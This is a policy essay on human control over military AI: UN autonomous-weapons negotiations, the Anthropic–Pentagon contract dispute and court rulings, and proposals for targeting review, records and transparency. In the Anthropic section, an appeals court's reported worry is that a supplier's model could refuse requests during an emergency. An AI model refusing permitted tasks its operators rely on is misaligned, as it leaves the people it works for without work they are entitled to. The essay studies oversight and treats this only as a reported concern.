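The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts met for 30 days to work out what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

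Their draft of July 2026 was much more specific than any of the national formulas. In a statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch picked out four components of human control that it wanted states to keep:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical.
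- People limit the scale of its use, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
- Only a person can change its targets or the limits of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also supported the draft's ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

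Much of this detail was gone by 4 September, when the group adopted its report. The day before, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained one deletion, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The deleted paragraph concerned making, acquiring and transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He removed all of it because some states rejected the word "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

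Delegations raised other losses the following week at a preparatory meeting, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil and Ireland regretted the removal of references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway regretted the loss of the requirement that a person authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said instead that the group had needed more time on some subjects, including when states should review modified systems.

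The final text still requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that states use autonomous weapons lawfully, and it affirms that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" to modify both "control" and "judgment". Without that change, a government might argue that limits built into the software are a form of control. Italy understood the text to mean that people can exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. Turkey said the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September. Russia also calls human control important, but wants each state to choose its own methods. The agreement is real, but states with very different practices could all claim to comply with it.

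The definition of an autonomous weapon may be more useful. In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rules by selling a self-targeting drone as a reconnaissance aircraft. He also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category such as "tanks". If the weapon decides which tanks to attack, it counts as autonomous even though a person chose the category.

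### The vote and the Geneva conference

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, the news site Anews reports. The General Assembly does not need consensus to adopt resolutions, but they do not oblige states to negotiate.

The consensus rule mattered again at the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States also did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 that said so during the conference. Either figure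 is a large majority of the convention's 128 members.

The states compromised on a mandate for the experts to work in 2027 and 2028 on an instrument that applies the law of war to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

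Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, states would still have to adopt it by consensus, and it would bind only those that accepted it. National policy will matter more for at least the next two years.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters of a treaty want rules in place before armed forces build their tactics around autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly warned that these weapons could become entrenched in military practice. The worry is sensible, given Bode's finding that decades of automatic air defence led states to accept a weaker kind of control. Austria fears that without a treaty, each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand adds that one would set common standards and make existing law easier to enforce.

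The UN human rights office has a different concern, that armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that find and attack people. A treaty would not deter criminals directly, but it could make the weapons harder to obtain by limiting who may manufacture and sell them. The deletion of the paragraph on manufacture and transfer is therefore a serious loss.

Russia replies that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm that war causes. Hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies, but states have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding lasers, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Russia's claim about reduced harm is plausible for some weapons, such as one that attacks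 only radars in an empty area. That is a reason to permit those weapons under conditions, as the regulatory half of a treaty would do.

The United States gives a more practical reason for going slowly. Its delegation wants several more years of detailed legal and technical work, in subgroups if necessary, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Reviewing a modified weapon is a technical problem, and mistakes about it in a treaty could be hard to correct. However, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade, and experts could do the same work while states negotiate a binding text. India is also cautious and warns against stigmatising new technology or ignoring the different threats that countries face.

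Singapore's objection is harder to answer. Its delegate said many see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but doubted that one would be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines offers evidence on both sides. Supporters negotiated it outside the convention, and most countries gave up these mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states could probably change what most armies buy, but it would be under the most strain in the kind of war the leading powers are preparing for.

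Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum if the convention fails. Moving the talks there would remove the veto, but South Africa, which supports a treaty, cautioned that splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. Waiting until 2028 gives the major powers another chance to join but means two more years without specific international rules.

### Most targeting software lies outside the talks

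If the July draft had become a binding treaty unchanged, the captain would have had to limit where and for how long the gun stayed on, and keep a way of switching it off. The clerk's work would not have changed, because a person approves every name, so the software does not attack anything by itself.

In den Bosch's reading of the definition might narrow this gap slightly. If a targeting network could send its recommendations straight to a drone, and the approval step were only a setting an administrator could disable, the network would arguably be capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself. Governments would probably resist that interpretation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar proposal more openly, arguing that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring much more software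 under review, but a rule written for weapons could still fail to cover a system like Lavender, which only supplies names.

The UN has begun to discuss military AI more broadly in a separate process. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch called in its briefing for the meeting for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, that the data was reliable, that speed and scale did not exceed what users could mentally handle, and that people made deliberate and informed decisions about life and death.

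These conditions describe the clerk's problem much better than the texts on autonomous weapons do. But the ban is very broad, and "basis" is hard to define. The ban clearly covers a strike on a man because Lavender gave him a high score, but it is less clear whether it covers a strike on a warehouse because an analyst first noticed trucks that software had marked. A literal reading might also stop an army from using AI to notice a school bus beside a launcher. A narrower moratorium on software that nominates people would be easier to defend, since that software's errors are especially hard to detect and the harm is irreversible. Outsiders would still struggle to check whether an army was complying with it.

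In its briefing, Human Rights Watch criticises recent political declarations on "responsible" military AI, partly because vague language can obscure duties that states already have under existing law. It wants states to explain how those duties apply and to identify where they need new rules. Governments that consider existing law sufficient could agree to the first request without conceding anything about a treaty.

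In the Minab case, the UN fact-finding mission needed no new rule about AI to conclude that the United States had failed to verify its target, but it reached that conclusion more than six months after the children had died. A more specific rule, such as a duty to compare every planned target with a recent image, would have specified beforehand what staff had to do. A government could adopt such a rule in its own doctrine immediately. The new American targeting doctrine, as NDTV reports, recognises that AI-supported decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

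The broadest promises of 2026 came from outside the UN. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's account of the meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, both statements would cover AI used for decision support. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, so it is unclear which decisions it covers or what "involved" means. Even the clerk's part in a strike could count as involvement. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, recorded in the published accounts of their meeting, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

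### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that sell AI can also set limits on its use. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, and worried about what AI surveillance would do to civil liberties. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations.

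After the negotiations failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response.

The campaign against Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a late-March Washington Post report that described the model as still "deeply embedded in the military's systems". Claude's reported work in Iran included helping to identify priority targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. This apparently did not conflict with Anthropic's two restrictions because people approved the strikes, so the contract had the same gap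 as the UN drafts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly defending its restrictions, and had given it no chance to respond. She also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's proposal to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, made days before he called the company a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

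Anthropic lost the second lawsuit, in Washington, which concerned a different legal rule. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under that rule by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more refusals. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

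The two courts also emphasised different technical facts. Lin found that Anthropic has no back door into models that run on national security systems, so it could not switch Claude off during a battle. The appeals court focused on restrictions the company builds in before delivery. Both courts can be right, because a commander might have no reason to fear remote interference and still find in an emergency that the model refuses a request.

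The judges dealt with retaliation, fair procedure and the government's power to exclude a supplier. Neither ruling decided whether the military may use a language model in an autonomous weapon. Lin said the department was free to choose another company.

Trump's June memorandum is meant to prevent a similar conflict with other suppliers. It requires contract terms that prevent companies from blocking, disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems that national security agencies rely on. It also tells officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum requires these systems to be reliable and controllable, but the government will decide whether they meet that requirement.

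### Who should decide what the software may do

The Pentagon has a good argument about legitimacy, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander who relied on five products might have to follow five different policies. A supplier that could change its terms during a war would have power over military operations that no democracy should give to a private firm. People who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might not admire a company that refused to let its software help protect civilians.

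Anthropic's case rests partly on having tested the model, so it may know better than the buyer where the model fails. Engineers who design a bridge for 20-tonne trucks can refuse to certify it for 40-tonne ones without dictating transport policy. This comparison suits Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which was about reliability. It is weaker for surveillance, where the company was making a political judgment and the worry would remain even if the model made no mistakes. Anthropic is entitled to refuse to sell on those grounds, but its refusal does not determine what the state may do.

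Supplier limits are also fragile because they depend on the company being hard to replace, and the Pentagon can look for a competitor with fewer conditions. A supplier may also know little about how the military uses its model on classified networks, which makes the terms difficult to enforce. But Anthropic's position had one clear benefit, because it forced a public argument about uses that officials and contractors would otherwise have settled in private.

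"Any lawful use" is a weak limit on AI for decision support because the law contains few detailed limits. Much of the detail comes from doctrine and directives that the Pentagon writes and can change by itself, without announcing it. The April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine became public knowledge only because Bloomberg obtained it.

In a democracy, the legislature seems the best body to decide which uses are permitted. Its rules would apply to every supplier, and the public could see them. The House Armed Services Committee has taken a step in this direction by proposing to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, which would cover the decision-support software that the UN talks leave out. But legislators work slowly and know less than engineers about how a model fails, so they could set the main prohibitions and leave technical limits to legal reviewers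 and testers, who can revise them as the software changes.

Suppliers would still have an important part in this arrangement. If Anthropic had tested a model for summarising intelligence but not for ranking targets, the contract could state that. The Pentagon would be free to test the model for the new task, but an officer could not assume that somebody already had.

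## How the targeting process can be redesigned around human judgment

Laws and contracts can rule out some uses of software, but an armed force still has to decide who makes which judgments before a strike. Much of the debate about redesigning the targeting process is about when people should make them. Some want people to make the important decisions early, when they choose a system's goals, data and limits, while others want a person to judge each target shortly before the strike.

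### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for early human judgment in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He considers last-minute human overrides the least trustworthy way to correct a military system's errors, because the person must decide quickly, under stress and with incomplete information. In the essay's main example, troops know little about a threat except that intelligence has linked it to a white van, so any white van they see might be carrying explosives or might be harmless.

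The troops can let a bomber through or kill innocent people, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Santoro wants commanders to settle that balance beforehand. Suppose a commander considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a missed threat. Leaving aside the law's other conditions, the lowest probability of a threat that would justify a strike is

threshold = cost of a wrong strike ÷ (cost of a wrong strike + cost of a missed threat)

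which gives 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. A soldier whose friend died that morning might fire at 50%, while a calmer one might wait for 99%. Fixing the threshold early protects the people in the van from that variation.

Suppose software puts the probability for one van at 93%, based on its route and timing. The van stops short of a checkpoint, and six children climb out with school bags. The soldier at the checkpoint can see them, but the software, which is following the van by radar, can't. The commander who set the threshold never thought about this case.

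Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a website for military professionals, argues instead that earlier human input cannot substitute for control at the point of use, and that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed. The ICRC (2026) similarly holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgment of the specific context. But it assigns that judgment to the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, so the task does not fall only on the last person in the chain.

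Santoro replies that if a cue is regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put it in the model. He adds that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a stressed soldier will probably do no better. The first reply is right about future vans, but adding the cue later would not protect these children. The second assumes that the soldier and the software have the same information. This soldier knows more than the system, so Santoro's objection to relying on an operator without extra information doesn't apply.

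A late check is therefore worth having when the person has information that the system lacks, and the time and authority to use it. The soldier at the checkpoint meets those conditions, but the clerk who has a name, a score and 20 seconds does not. Santoro suggests that operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in what it attacks. This is useful, but they might notice only after several wrong strikes.

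The two positions are compatible if late judgment can only make the force more cautious. The commander fixes the threshold at 90%, nobody at the checkpoint may lower it, and the soldier who sees the children may cancel the strike. However, a bomber who learned of the rule could exploit it by bringing passengers.

### The 361st nomination

Reviewers need enough time for a late check to work, and the most direct way to protect that time is to limit how many nominations each of them receives. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Bode and the political scientist Anna Nadibaidze prepared with 49 experts, includes limits on the overall speed of decision-making but suggests no figure. A commander can calculate one:

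daily capacity = reviewers × hours × nominations per hour

Ten reviewers who each work 12 hours a day without breaks and spend 20 minutes on each nomination can handle 10 × 12 × 3, or 360 a day. If each takes two hours of breaks, the total falls to 300. If two people also review every nomination separately, it falls to 150.

Suppose the reviewers do manage 360 targets in a day, and the software produces one more. The commander should hold it until the next day rather than squeeze it in with a five-minute check. If it is more urgent than a target already on the list, it should take that target's place. For example, a launcher preparing to fire would go to the front of the list and replace a warehouse that will still be there in the morning. The commander could also reserve 30 of the 360 places for targets that appear during the day.

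If reviewers can assess 360 nominations a day and the system produces more than that every day, the commander needs more reviewers or a system that nominates fewer targets. At 500 nominations a day, the backlog would grow by 140 a day and reach 980 after a week. By then, much of the information about the oldest nominations would be out of date.

A limit means that some genuine targets survive. Superiors may also treat 360 as a quota and ask why the reviewers approved so few. They may let the software's ranking determine which 360 nominations people see, which gives the software a large part of the choice. Reviewing a small random sample of the rest would at least show what the ranking leaves out.

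The evidence for a limit is indirect. Heavy workloads make people more likely to defer to machines, but the toolkit's recommendations are based on the experience of its 49 contributors, and the project did not test the recommendations in trials. The 20-minute figure is only an assumption. An armed force would have to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch in 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and use the results to set the limit.

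### Pauses, second sources and expiry dates

Some targets need more than the standard review. The AutoPractices Project recommends deliberately slowing the tempo, which it calls "tactical patience", and having several operators review targeting decisions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes automatically sending ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. If 36 nominations received an hour each, the ten reviewers could handle 288 nominations a day instead of 360.

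A pause helps only if someone uses it to learn something, for example by sending a drone back for another look. What triggers the pause also matters. A rule that paused strikes on schools would not have stopped the strike on the school in Minab, because the database listed the building as part of a naval base, but a rule that paused strikes on any building without a recent image probably would have.

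A second check should use data that played no part in the nomination. *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026) recommends that users compare a system's output with other sources of intelligence, partly to maintain their own skills. To limit anchoring, the second analyst should write down what the new evidence shows before reading the target file.

This can take a lot of resources. If every check occupied a drone for half an hour, 360 checks would take 180 flight hours, enough to keep seven or eight drones in the air around the clock. A new satellite image takes far fewer resources and is enough to check many buildings, but it can't show who is carrying a phone. The best evidence for this measure is Minab, where a comparison with a current image would have revealed a playground.

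At Minab, the wrong entry stayed on the target list because nobody corrected it. If the evidence behind an entry had an expiry date, the target would drop off the list unless somebody renewed the evidence. Evidence of a building's use might stay valid for 90 days, evidence of who owns a phone for one day, and evidence of a truck's position for a few minutes. The AutoPractices Project similarly recommends limiting how long people may use the software itself before they review, update or retest it.

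Renewing 10,000 fixed targets every 90 days would mean about 111 renewals a day. At 20 minutes each, that is 37 hours of work a day, or five analysts on eight-hour shifts. Analysts might renew entries without checking them. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a review alone should not be enough to renew an entry, and the analyst should have to attach new evidence. No trial seems to have tested this kind of rule for targets, and the right periods would depend on the war. In a city full of displaced families, 90 days would be far too long even for a building.

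### People who can stop a strike

A reviewer who finds a problem must also be able to act on it. Soldiers must already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a reviewer usually has only a doubt. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* requires, among other conditions, that authorised staff can reject an output without breaking the workflow. If approval takes one tap and rejection takes a ten-minute form and a call from a superior, the design favours approval.

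Unequal blame has the same effect. A reviewer who expects ten times as much blame for wrongly rejecting a target as for wrongly approving one would approve a target with a 9% chance of being genuine, while the commander in the van example wanted at least a 90% chance. Removing the penalty for honest refusals would narrow that gap. Superiors could count completed reviews instead of approved targets, and send disputed refusals to an officer who has no stake in the number of strikes.

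Some reviewers would then refuse too often, because refusing is safe for them and any resulting harm falls on troops elsewhere. Commanders would need to check samples of rejections as well as approvals. The AutoPractices Project expects organisations that value honest feedback to do better than those that put speed first. This is plausible, but it is expert opinion, and changing an organisation's culture is much harder than changing its forms.

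Three civilian-harm specialists working 12-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of the day's 36 high-risk targets, studying who lives and works nearby. This review needs few staff, provided someone has already identified the right 36. The specialists' work would be more valuable earlier, when planners choose which areas and kinds of target to pursue. Even the officials in the Minab inquiry did not know whether such a review would have saved the school, so the case for these specialists rests more on the gap they fill than on measured results.

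Training should cover the system's failures. The AutoPractices Project recommends simulations of unusual cases, ambiguous cases and breakdowns, and retraining whenever an update changes the system. Experiments on training and explanations have had mixed results, so an armed force should measure the effect on its own staff. Instructors could put 20 known errors into a practice list of 200 nominations and count how many each reviewer finds. The result would show reviewers how many errors they miss, which a lecture on automation bias would not. The exercise takes staff away from operations, and the planned eight-hour course for Maven operators leaves little time for it.

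Finally, each judgment needs a named person responsible for it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish warn about the "moral crumple zone", in which a system includes a person mainly to absorb the blame. Making only the final approver responsible would create one. A better arrangement would name the analyst who vouched for what a building is, the officer who set the threshold, and the commander who accepted the expected harm to civilians.

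Santoro would extend the military's existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed the test procedure in good faith would be held less responsible than one who ignored a known fault. This approach requires record-keeping, and people who fear blame may hide mistakes. But a named owner could have made a difference at Minab, because the analyst who noticed the school in 2019 would have had someone to tell who was required to reply.

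### Three plans for the whole process

All these measures apply late in the process, and several groups want to start much earlier. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that human agency cannot depend only on the end of targeting. They want armed forces to build it in at every stage of a system's life, from before development to the review after use.

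The AutoPractices toolkit turns this life-cycle approach into recommendations. Lawyers, soldiers, engineers, campaigners and others made suggestions through surveys, interviews and workshops, which the team sorted into 54 sets of practices across nine stages. Eleven sets belong to the stage before anyone builds the system, and only six to command and use in operations. The practices aim to help people foresee what a system will do in its context, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use.

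Officials might begin by writing down that the truck-recognition software may identify vehicles but not nominate buildings as targets. Designers would show analysts the data behind each suggestion and several possible responses, without nudging them toward one. Independent testers would check whether the software worked and whether users understood the display. In operations, staff could slow the system down, override it or switch it off. Afterwards, a record like an aircraft's black box would help developers find out what went wrong.

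*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), from an earlier stage of the project, also reported the principle that AI should not reduce human decisions to a veto or nominal approval. This principle would rule out the clerk's job as it stands. But the toolkit is deliberately broad. It sets no minimum review time and does not rank the 54 sets, so an army could adopt the 20 cheapest and leave its reviewers as rushed as before.

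NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study on 14 January 2026. The study treats human control as a joint product of people, machines and organisations, and identifies 17 possible methods for maintaining it, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The methods range from design guidelines to measures of how well operators understand a situation. A "bowtie model" connects the individual user with the system, the organisation and society. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* adds that the study found no universal solution and recommends that designers involve users and others from the start.

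The most practical part of this work is a list of sample requirements that the research group drafted and Boardman and McNeish published in their paper. The list builds on six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team had developed:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or through limits set in advance
- time to decide and intervene
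- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system
- the ability to predict its behaviour.

Each dimension becomes a requirement that engineers must meet. For example, the system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project has to fill in the bracketed value and test it with users. A buyer could require that trained reviewers, working at the planned pace, catch at least 80% of the wrong nominations in a realistic trial. If they caught only 50%, the buyer could reject the system, change the display or lower the pace.

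The brackets could also make the requirement fail, because a project team under pressure could enter "20 seconds" and pass its own test unless the test also counts missed errors. The NATO STO summary of the symposium where Boardman and McNeish's paper appeared refers to human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)".

The American proposal, which *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) calls Synthesized Command and Control, goes further toward early judgment. Annett and Giordano work at the US National Defense University, but their proposal does not represent government policy. In their model, people provide context, judgment and accountability, while AI provides speed and predictions. The model includes outputs that people can inspect, records of decisions, and mandatory human checkpoints once a decision crosses a defined level of escalation.

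Their later Breaking Defense article, *Synthesized Command & Control*, relies much more on the software. It argues that by the time an AI asks a person to approve a strike, the AI may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little choice. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. The article therefore proposes translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide the software throughout.

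Their mathematical sketch sorts the system's behaviour by how quickly it changes. A(f) is the AI agent's activity at each frequency f, and W(f) is a weighting that the designers set. Applying W to A gives S(f), the resulting behaviour, much as a stereo equaliser adjusts bass and treble separately. The weighting keeps slow components strong, such as the commander's intent and policy limits. It strengthens or weakens fast reactions to local events depending on the circumstances.

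It is hard to see how this would handle the white van. The software should respond in opposite ways to children climbing out and a driver suddenly accelerating toward the checkpoint, but both are fast local events, so frequency doesn't distinguish them. Annett and Giordano are also exploring fuzzy logic, which represents matters of degree. However, they report no tests and do not show how a designer would turn "spare civilians" into a weight, so their remedy is weaker than their diagnosis of late approval.

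In all three plans, control depends on more than a final signature. When the children appear, the AutoPractices approach would give the soldier a way to intervene, and NATO's sample requirements would require engineers to show that the soldier had time to use it. The later American version relies mostly on designers having already planned for the case. An armed force could combine them by encoding firm limits, such as the 90% threshold, and then testing whether people can still stop a strike within those limits. NATO's approach seems the best starting point because a system can clearly fail its tests.

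### Would a slower force lose?

The most serious objection to all of this is that the enemy may not wait. An army that reviews every target for 20 minutes could lose guns and soldiers to one that fires at once.

The share of the targeting process taken up by review depends on how long the other steps take. If finding a target, planning the attack and launching it take six hours, cutting the review from 20 minutes to 20 seconds shortens the whole process by only about 5%. Once software has reduced those steps to ten minutes, a 20-minute review takes up two-thirds of the total time. Commanders will therefore face more pressure to shorten the review as the other steps get faster, even if it takes no longer than before.

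Volume and delay need different remedies. On 12-hour shifts, 28 reviewers could spend the standard 20 minutes on each of 1,000 nominations in a day, and 56 could review each one twice. Trained targeting staff are scarce, but these are small numbers for a force that can carry out 1,000 strikes a day. An army that wants more targets can usually hire and train more reviewers instead of shortening reviews.

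Extra staff do not help when each target is urgent, because every one still waits 20 minutes. In that case, it is better to make the judgment in advance. Before an artillery battle, a commander could authorise strikes for the next six hours on enemy guns that radar detects firing from an area staff have just checked for civilians. A drone operator who saw a family enter the area could suspend the authorisation. The commander would have made a real decision about a narrow class of targets, and friendly artillery could return fire within seconds.

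Boardman and McNeish accept this kind of prior control where live supervision isn't feasible, provided that planners have thought through the moral and legal contingencies. The obstacles to live supervision they list include jammed communications, very short response times, too many systems for people to supervise, and too much information for them to process. Jamming and short response times often come from the enemy or from physics. If the armed force's own decisions have created too many systems or too much information, as they may, it can also deploy fewer systems or accept fewer target nominations.

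Annett and Giordano suggest deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. Many hard cases are both high-risk and urgent. If a van that may be a threat is 30 seconds from a checkpoint and also near a market, the commander must have decided beforehand whether risk or urgency takes priority, and the soldiers at the checkpoint may die if the decision is to wait.

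An army that reviews its targets carefully will sometimes lose one that a less careful enemy would have hit, but it will also waste fewer attacks on people and buildings that were no threat. Whether this benefit outweighs the delay depends on the war, and a commander can estimate it only by recording how many targets escaped during review and how many errors the reviewers caught.

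## What openness can restore

An armed force can find out how many errors its reviewers catch only if it keeps records and lets somebody study them. People who demand this usually call it openness or transparency, but neither word has a settled meaning. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, finds that some governments use "transparency" to mean telling outsiders how they test their systems, while others mean only that their own commanders understand the systems. Software developers call a program or model "open" when anyone can download it.

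In the debate about human control, the most useful question about openness is which groups can inspect and challenge a system, its use and its results. Four groups need different information, and it makes a difference only if they can act on it.

| Who looks | What they need to see | What they could do | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and reviewers | Sources, age of the data, uncertainty, other options | Reject or postpone a target | One strike |
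| The armed force | Logs, test results, the supplier's model | Suspend, correct or replace a system | Later strikes that use it |
| Courts and legislatures | Contracts, strike records, witnesses | Order disclosure, award compensation, change laws or budgets | The rules |
| The public | Which systems are in use and whom they harmed | Publish contrary evidence, protest, vote | The pressure on officials |

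Suppose the AI agent recorded two weeks ago that the repair shop beside the warehouse had closed. The shop has since reopened, but nobody questions the note, and the strike kills four people in the shop. An operator could have noticed the note's date before the strike. Afterwards, the armed force could look for other strikes that relied on old notes, a court could ask who had accepted this note, and a neighbour could publish a photograph of the open shop.

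### What operators can see in time

Following the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, Marijan distinguishes display transparency, which shows users what a system is doing while it is doing it, from explainability, which gives them the reasons afterwards. Meerveld and Lindelauf show why the available time matters. An underwater drone may have to identify a mine immediately from noisy signals, so its operator needs a live display with confidence levels. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can go through the calculations in detail.

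For the warehouse, the date on the note is probably the most useful item to display, and showing it takes almost no effort. It would also help the operator to see where the note came from, how certain the agent was and which options it had discarded. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that oversight may be an illusion if the person has only the same inputs as the machine. However clear the screen is, an operator who reads "shop closed" and has no other source can't tell that this is wrong, but an old date gives them a reason to send a drone.

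Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". Traceability means being able to follow an output back to the data, the model version and the people behind it. This is a sensible standard for reviewers, particularly since experiments on explanations have had mixed results. A trail that leads to a two-week-old note is more useful to them than an account of how a neural network weighs words. Marijan points out that investigators need more, because they may have to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person misused it.

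If each of the four items takes 15 seconds to read, an operator needs a minute just to read them all, before checking any. An operator with 20 seconds will finish one and start another. One who notices the date but has no authority to postpone the strike can't save the people in the shop either. The display may even make the operator's position worse, because a superior can later say that the date was there for anyone to see.

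Human Rights Watch lists five sources of opacity, and a better screen would mainly help with the first three:

- The system gives no readable account of its reasoning.
- Users don't know what data went into it.
- Sensors, classifiers and interfaces interact in ways that are hard to follow.
- Classification rules or trade secrets hide information.
- Users lack documentation, training or time.

Ministries and suppliers create the last two, so they would have to change their own rules and schedules.

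### What an armed force can learn from its own records

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* gives the most detailed proposal for such records. Its logs would include the model and version, the prompts, the rules triggered, any human intervention and the outcome. After the warehouse strike, when staff would otherwise know only that one shop had been open, an auditor could use the logs to find every target that relied on an agent's note more than a week old. Suppose there are 60, and the force has already struck 45. A commander could suspend the other 15 that afternoon, and analysts could recheck all 60 in 20 hours of work, at 20 minutes each.

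Governments accept this kind of openness most readily. An American-led declaration on military AI from 2023, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, calls for methods, data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. Each state develops its own procedures, and this provision doesn't require it to show the results to anyone else.

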